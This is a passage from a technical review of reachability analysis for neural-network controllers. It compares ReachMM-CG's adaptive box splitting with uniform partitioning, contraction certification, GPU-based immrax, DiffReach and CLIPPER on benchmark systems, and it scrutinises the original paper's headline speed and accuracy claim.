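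For example, suppose $\dot{x}_1 = x_1x_2$, the known trajectory stays at the origin, and both variables range from −1 to 1. The ordinary Jacobian's first row is $(x_2, x_1)$, which contributes up to $1 + 1 = 2$ to the matrix measure. The mixed version fixes $x_2$ at 0 in the first entry, so the row contributes at most 1. In the tutorial's robot-arm example, the mixed version gives much tighter reachable sets than the ordinary Jacobian. Theorem 1 also compares a box with a single trajectory, so a similar refinement could probably lower its $c$.

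Other work proves contraction in advance instead of estimating growth during a run. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, trains a controller together with a contraction metric, a second network that defines how to measure distance at each state. Contraction requires a certain matrix to have no positive eigenvalue at any state in the region. Davydov bounds every entry of this matrix over a box, builds a single worst-case matrix from the bounds and checks its largest eigenvalue. If the check fails, one can cut the box into $2^n$ smaller boxes and repeat the check on each. ReachMM-CG cuts boxes in the same way, but it uses a predicted width instead of a failed check to decide when to cut.

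Davydov tested the method on an inverted pendulum, using equal boxes, initially 256, instead of adaptive splitting. Training gradually enlarged the certified region until it covered angles up to 160 degrees either side of upright and angular speeds up to 5.33 radians per second. The derivation sets the required decay rate to 0 for simplicity, so the check ensures only that distances don't grow. Guaranteeing that they shrink exponentially requires the stricter check with a positive rate.

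Splitting the boxes can't remove all the looseness in this test, because some of it comes from using absolute values for every off-diagonal entry in the worst-case matrix. For example, a three-by-three matrix in which every entry is −1 has no positive eigenvalue, but after its off-diagonal entries are replaced with their absolute values, its largest eigenvalue is 1 and it fails the test.

*Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) replaces this test with an exact one. For a matrix whose entries are known only as intervals, the new test finds the worst case by checking $2^n$ combinations of entries, where $n$ is the number of state variables. With ten state variables, it checks 1,024 combinations, while checking every combination of extreme entries would take more than $10^{30}$ checks.

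Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan also rearrange the contraction condition so that variables appear less often, because interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as independent. In their one-dimensional example, the usual form gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, while the rearranged form gives a range from −5 to 0 for the same quantity, which proves that it is never positive.

With this method, they trained a controller for a ten-variable model of a quadrotor drone in 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certified region extends 10 metres from the origin along each position axis, and they divided it into 100 equal boxes over two of the tilt angles for training. The certified rate of decay is 0.1, so distances in the learned metric halve about every seven seconds. The ratio between these distances and ordinary distances can vary by a factor of up to about seven, so two trajectories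 are guaranteed to be closer in ordinary distance than they started only after about 20 seconds.

The guarantee also requires the trajectories to stay inside the certified region, and Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov do not yet prove that they do. In their simulations, some trajectories left the region and later returned. A reachability method could check whether trajectories from a given set of starting states stay inside, but certified contraction doesn't ensure that the method's boxes will stay small, as the damped rotation with $a = 0.5$ shows.

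## How much did it improve on uniform partitioning?

Five of the published comparisons use the same two depth limits for ReachMM-CG and uniform partitioning, so that only the adaptive splitting differs. In these, ReachMM-CG took 14% to 43% less time, and in four of the five it also gave a smaller set. The larger improvement advertised in the paper appears to come from a comparison with a different tool. Much of that improvement comes from making fewer network verification calls, which ReachMM could already do.

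### The vehicle

Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the algorithm on the four-variable vehicle over 1.25 seconds, or five control intervals. The network has two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons each. Jafarpour and colleagues had trained it on data from 65,000 simulated trajectories to imitate a model predictive controller, which picks each input by optimising over a short stretch of the future.

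The vehicle starts near the point (8, 8). Its position is uncertain by 0.2 in each coordinate, and its heading and speed by 0.02 each. The table shows the volume of the smallest single box around the final over-approximation and the mean times over 100 runs. The thresholds apply to the two position coordinates.

| Splitting | Depths $(D_p, D_N)$ | Time (s) | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (2, 1) | 1.851 | 1.988 |
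| Adaptive, ε = 0.2 | (2, 1) | 1.583 | 1.689 |
| Adaptive, ε = 0.25 | (2, 1) | 1.243 | 1.846 |
| Uniform | (2, 2) | 4.274 | 0.803 |
| Adaptive, ε = 0.2 | (2, 2) | 3.332 | 0.787 |
| Adaptive, ε = 0.25 | (2, 2) | 2.636 | 0.986 |

With a threshold of 0.2 and depths (2, 1), adaptive splitting takes 14% less time than uniform splitting, and the volume is 15% smaller. With the same threshold and depths (2, 2), it takes 22% less time, but the volume is only 2% smaller. If the volume counts all four state variables, the 15% reduction shortens the sides of the box by only about 4% on average.

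The method can end with a smaller box even though it skips some splits, probably because late splits also divide the accumulated error.

The looser threshold of 0.25 saves more time, but at (2, 2) the volume is 23% larger than with uniform splitting. This trade-off can still be useful. Halving all four variables once or twice gives 16 or 256 cells, each with its own network bounds, and the threshold lets the user choose a number in between.

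Verification depth matters much more than adaptivity here. Both uniform runs use 256 cells, but when the number of cells that get their own CROWN run rises from 16 to 256, the volume falls by 60% and the computation takes 2.3 times as long. No adaptive run at a fixed verification depth changes the volume nearly as much.

### The double integrator

The comparison with other methods uses the double integrator, with position and velocity as its state variables and steps of one time unit:

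$$x_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} x_t + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} u_t .$$

The network has two hidden layers, with only ten and five neurons. The position starts between 2.5 and 3, the velocity starts between −0.25 and 0.25, and the run lasts five steps. This time, size is measured by the area of the union of the cells, which is fairer to partitioning methods than the area of a single box around them all.

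Besides ReachMM, the comparison includes three methods:

- ReachLP-Uniform cuts the initial set into equal cells and bounds each one with linear programming.
- ReachLP-GSG uses the same bounds, but random simulations guide where it cuts.
- ReachLipBnB uses branch-and-bound, with limits on how fast the network's output can change.

Each method ran at a cheap setting and an expensive one, again with times averaged over 100 runs.

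| Method | Setting | Time (s) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachMM-CG | ε = 0.1, depths (3, 1) | 0.079 | 0.10 |
| ReachMM-CG | ε = 0.05, depths (6, 2) | 0.833 | 0.0075 |
| ReachMM | depths (2, 2) | 0.259 | 0.15 |
| ReachMM | depths (6, 2) | 1.466 | 0.0090 |
| ReachLP-Uniform | 4 | 0.212 | 0.15 |
| ReachLP-Uniform | 16 | 3.149 | 0.010 |
| ReachLP-GSG | 55 network and plant evaluations | 0.913 | 0.53 |
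| ReachLP-GSG | 205 network and plant evaluations | 2.164 | 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | tolerance 0.1 | 0.956 | 0.54 |
| ReachLipBnB | tolerance 0.001 | 3.681 | 0.012 |

ReachMM-CG is the fastest method and has the smallest area at both budgets. The two other adaptive methods do worse than the uniform grids at the low budget, so whether adaptive splitting helps depends on how much computation each cut takes and how the method chooses its cuts.

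Harapanahalli and colleagues describe the ReachLP-Uniform settings of 4 and 16 as numbers of initial cells, but the results fit 4 and 16 divisions per variable better, which would make 16 and 256 cells. The time grows 15-fold between the two settings, close to the 16-fold increase expected with those cell counts. At the lower setting, the area also equals that of ReachMM with 16 cells, and Jafarpour and colleagues had shown that the two methods' bounds can coincide on linear systems.

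### Where the gain comes from

At depths (6, 2), adaptive splitting takes 43% less time than uniform ReachMM and produces a 17% smaller area. Both runs have the same depth limits, so this comparison is the cleanest evidence that adaptivity helps on this system.

The low-budget comparison is harder to interpret because the two methods ran at different settings, ReachMM-CG at (3, 1) and ReachMM at (2, 2). The adaptive run could use up to 64 cells with about four network verification calls per step, while the uniform run used 16 cells with 16 calls. The adaptive run took 31% of the time, but it made roughly a quarter of the calls. A uniform run at (3, 1) would show how much of the saving is due to adaptivity, but the published results don't include one.

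Adding cells without adding network verification calls accounts for much of the improvement. When uniform ReachMM goes from (2, 2) to (6, 2), the number of cells grows from 16 to 4,096, but the number of calls per step stays at 16. The area falls by 94%, and the computation takes 5.7 times as long. On these figures, an extra cell adds about 0.06 milliseconds per step, while a network verification call takes up to about 3 milliseconds.

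The result for the vehicle was nearly the opposite, with the reduction in volume coming from the extra calls. The sizes of the networks probably explain part of the difference. Bounds inherited from a large cell can stay fairly tight for a network with 15 hidden neurons, but for one with 200 they leave a larger error that more cells cannot remove. Which of the two depths to raise therefore depends on the controller.

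### The headline claim

Harapanahalli and colleagues report "a 33% accuracy improvement in a quarter of the time" compared with state-of-the-art partitioning algorithms on a benchmark example. They don't say which two runs these figures compare.

The paper's claim probably best matches the slower run of ReachLP-Uniform. ReachMM-CG takes 26% of that run's time, and the area from ReachLP-Uniform is 33% larger, which is a 25% reduction by the usual measure. The claim could also refer to the faster runs, where the area from ReachMM-CG is 33% smaller than that of ReachMM or ReachLP-Uniform. But ReachMM-CG takes 31% or 37% of their time, which is more than a quarter.

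If the first reading is right, uniform ReachMM makes it possible to divide the gain into two parts:

| Change | Time (s) | Speed-up | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachLP-Uniform, setting 16 | 3.149 | | 0.010 |
| Uniform ReachMM, depths (6, 2) | 1.466 | 2.1 times | 0.0090 |
| ReachMM-CG, depths (6, 2) | 0.833 | 1.8 times | 0.0075 |

The 2.1-fold speed-up comes from switching from ReachLP-Uniform to uniform ReachMM, and most of it is probably due to fewer network verification calls. With 256 cells and fresh bounds for each, ReachLP-Uniform would need 1,280 calls over the five steps, while uniform ReachMM needs 80. Adaptivity adds a further factor of 1.8 and most of the reduction in area. The headline figure for the new algorithm therefore includes savings that the older one had already achieved.

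### Which ReachMM was the baseline?

Harapanahalli and colleagues describe their baseline as partitioning only the initial set, but ReachMM as published repartitions at every time step. Either algorithm can give the tighter result.

For the rotating square, partitioning only once, at the start, works better. With four initial cells, the final width was 8.5 times the original, but redrawing the enclosing box after every turn brings it back to 16 times, no matter how many cells the method uses.

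Redrawing the partition does better when network error dominates in a contracting system. The initial cells then drift together and grow to the same width until they are nearly identical, which wastes the work of splitting. Splitting the box around them afresh gives narrower cells and tighter network bounds.

The baseline was probably ReachMM-CG without adaptive splitting. Its settings, a partition depth and a verification depth, are parameters of ReachMM-CG, which partitions the initial set uniformly when its threshold is zero. The comparison is therefore a good test of adaptive splitting, since little else changes, but it does not establish that ReachMM-CG beats the method Jafarpour and colleagues published.

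### What two small systems can't settle

Each experiment uses one system, one network and one starting set. Repeating a run 100 times makes the timing reliable but doesn't show how the gain would vary with another controller or starting set. Neither experiment includes a disturbance, although the algorithm allows for one. The results also measure the size of the reachable sets, not how many safety properties each method could prove.

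Harapanahalli and colleagues compared their method with outside methods only on the linear system. ReachLP can't handle nonlinear plants, and they did not time the nonlinear tools that they considered too slow to use while a controller runs. Their own method may not be fast enough either. The quickest vehicle run took 1.243 seconds to predict 1.25 seconds of motion, and the more accurate runs took two to three times as long as the motion.

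The user also has to choose the thresholds by hand. On the vehicle at (2, 2), raising the position threshold from 0.2 to 0.25 took the volume from slightly below the baseline's to 23% above it. The reported times exclude any trial runs needed to find good values.

The most serious limit is the number of variables, because each split halves the range of every variable. With ten variables, one split makes 1,024 cells, and splitting all of those makes over a million. Adaptivity can avoid splitting some cells, but it can't reduce the number of cells each split creates. A method that cuts one variable at a time would create only two cells per split, though it would need a good rule for choosing the variable.

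### Uniform cells on a graphics processor

A year later, the same three researchers weakened the case for using fewer cells with *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024), a toolbox that compiles this kind of box computation and can run many cells in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). They tested it on the vehicle model with a smaller starting set and uniform initial cells. The times in the table are in seconds, all use Euler integration, and exclude compilation.

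| Cells | ReachMM | immrax, ordinary processor | immrax, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0476 | 0.0112 | 0.0178 |
| 16 | 0.690 | 0.143 | 0.0207 |
| 256 | 11.0 | 1.44 | 0.0489 |
| 1,296 | 55.8 | 11.1 | 0.198 |

With 1,296 cells, the GPU version is about 280 times as fast as ReachMM. Compilation and other software changes account for a factor of five, and the GPU accounts for the rest. The GPU version's time also grows more slowly with the number of cells, which matters more for adaptive splitting. Going from one cell to 1,296 makes ReachMM take over a thousand times as long, but the GPU version only 11 times as long.

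Adaptive splitting saves time by leaving out cells that would contribute little. If 256 cells take less than three times as long as one, leaving out half of them saves little time. GPUs also work best on batches of a fixed size, and an adaptive tree changes size during the run. The advantage that Harapanahalli and colleagues measured in 2023 may therefore be much smaller on a GPU, or even disappear. The immrax experiment does not test this, because it compares the toolbox with ReachMM, not ReachMM-CG.

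Even with parallel hardware, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each variable's range into six parts gives 1,296 cells for four variables and about 60 million for ten.

### When more boxes are not enough

Faster computation also doesn't help if the boxes grow out of control. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) compared immrax with their own tool, DiffReach, on the equations of a twelve-variable quadrotor. DiffReach represents a set by a simple polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error, which preserves relationships between variables that a box discards.

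Over 128 random starting sets, immrax was slightly faster but gave much looser results. In up to 95% of cases, its numbers overflowed and the computed volume was infinite. Its sets remained very loose even after Shen and Chou cut each starting set into 64 uniform cells. Later, adaptive cuts might still have helped, although splitting a box that is already growing that fast only delays the problem.

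Splitting still helped DiffReach. In one test, using eight cells reduced the volume by 70% and raised the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. For long quadrotor runs, Shen and Chou split only the roll, pitch and yaw angles, which takes eight cells instead of the 4,096 needed to halve all twelve variables. The share of runs that ended with an infinite volume fell from 42% to 24%.

They also tested a robot arm with 40 state variables. With 512 cells, the bounds on the position of the arm's tip became 13% narrower in one direction and 27% narrower in the other, but the computation took about seven times as long. Halving the range of every variable just once would create about a trillion cells. Splitting can therefore be useful in high dimensions, but only if the method chooses which variables to split, which ReachMM-CG does not do.

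### Splitting along the trajectory

The closest later test of splitting during the run used CLIPPER, the branch-and-bound method from September 2026. Akinwande and colleagues limited two versions of CLIPPER to 96 cells each. One could split only the initial set, and the other could also split the set of states at later steps.

| System | Splits allowed | Time (s) | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
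| Unicycle, four variables | Initial set only | 86.1 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle, four variables | Any step | 107.9 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control, six variables | Initial set only | 2,272 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control, six variables | Any step | 2,619 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

Later splits made the final volume 27% smaller on the unicycle and 40% smaller on attitude control, but took 25% and 15% more time. These results support splitting along the trajectory to get tighter sets from a fixed number of cells. They are less informative about the growth test, because CLIPPER chooses its splits by estimating how much each one would improve the bound to be proved.

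CLIPPER can refine its bounds on the plant and the network together by splitting either states or the input range of a single neuron. In the main benchmark tests, it never split a neuron's input range. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the small controllers, since most of the error came from the plant. The bounds on a ReLU neuron are inexact when its input range includes zero, and on the unicycle this was true of only 7 of the 500 neurons.

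Those tests used the 2025 benchmarks from ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools, converted to discrete time. CLIPPER produced a result on 10 of 12 problems, CORA on eight and immrax on seven. Four of the 12 problems have specifications that do not hold, so a result on these means only that the tool computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that do hold.

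The tool immrax, which uses boxes that are fast to compute, handled a twelve-variable aeroplane model on which CORA failed, and its final set was the smallest of any tool's. But it could not solve the unicycle problem with two cells, or either of two robot-navigation problems with a fixed grid of 225 cells. CORA and CLIPPER solved all three. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on each, probably because its shapes can follow a set as it turns, while CLIPPER has to split more to compensate.

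These three problems would be a natural test for ReachMM-CG, because the systems have only four variables and a fixed grid of boxes was not enough. None of the three later papers reruns ReachMM-CG, so they don't directly compare its adaptive splitting with uniform cells on a GPU, richer shapes or CLIPPER's choice of splits.
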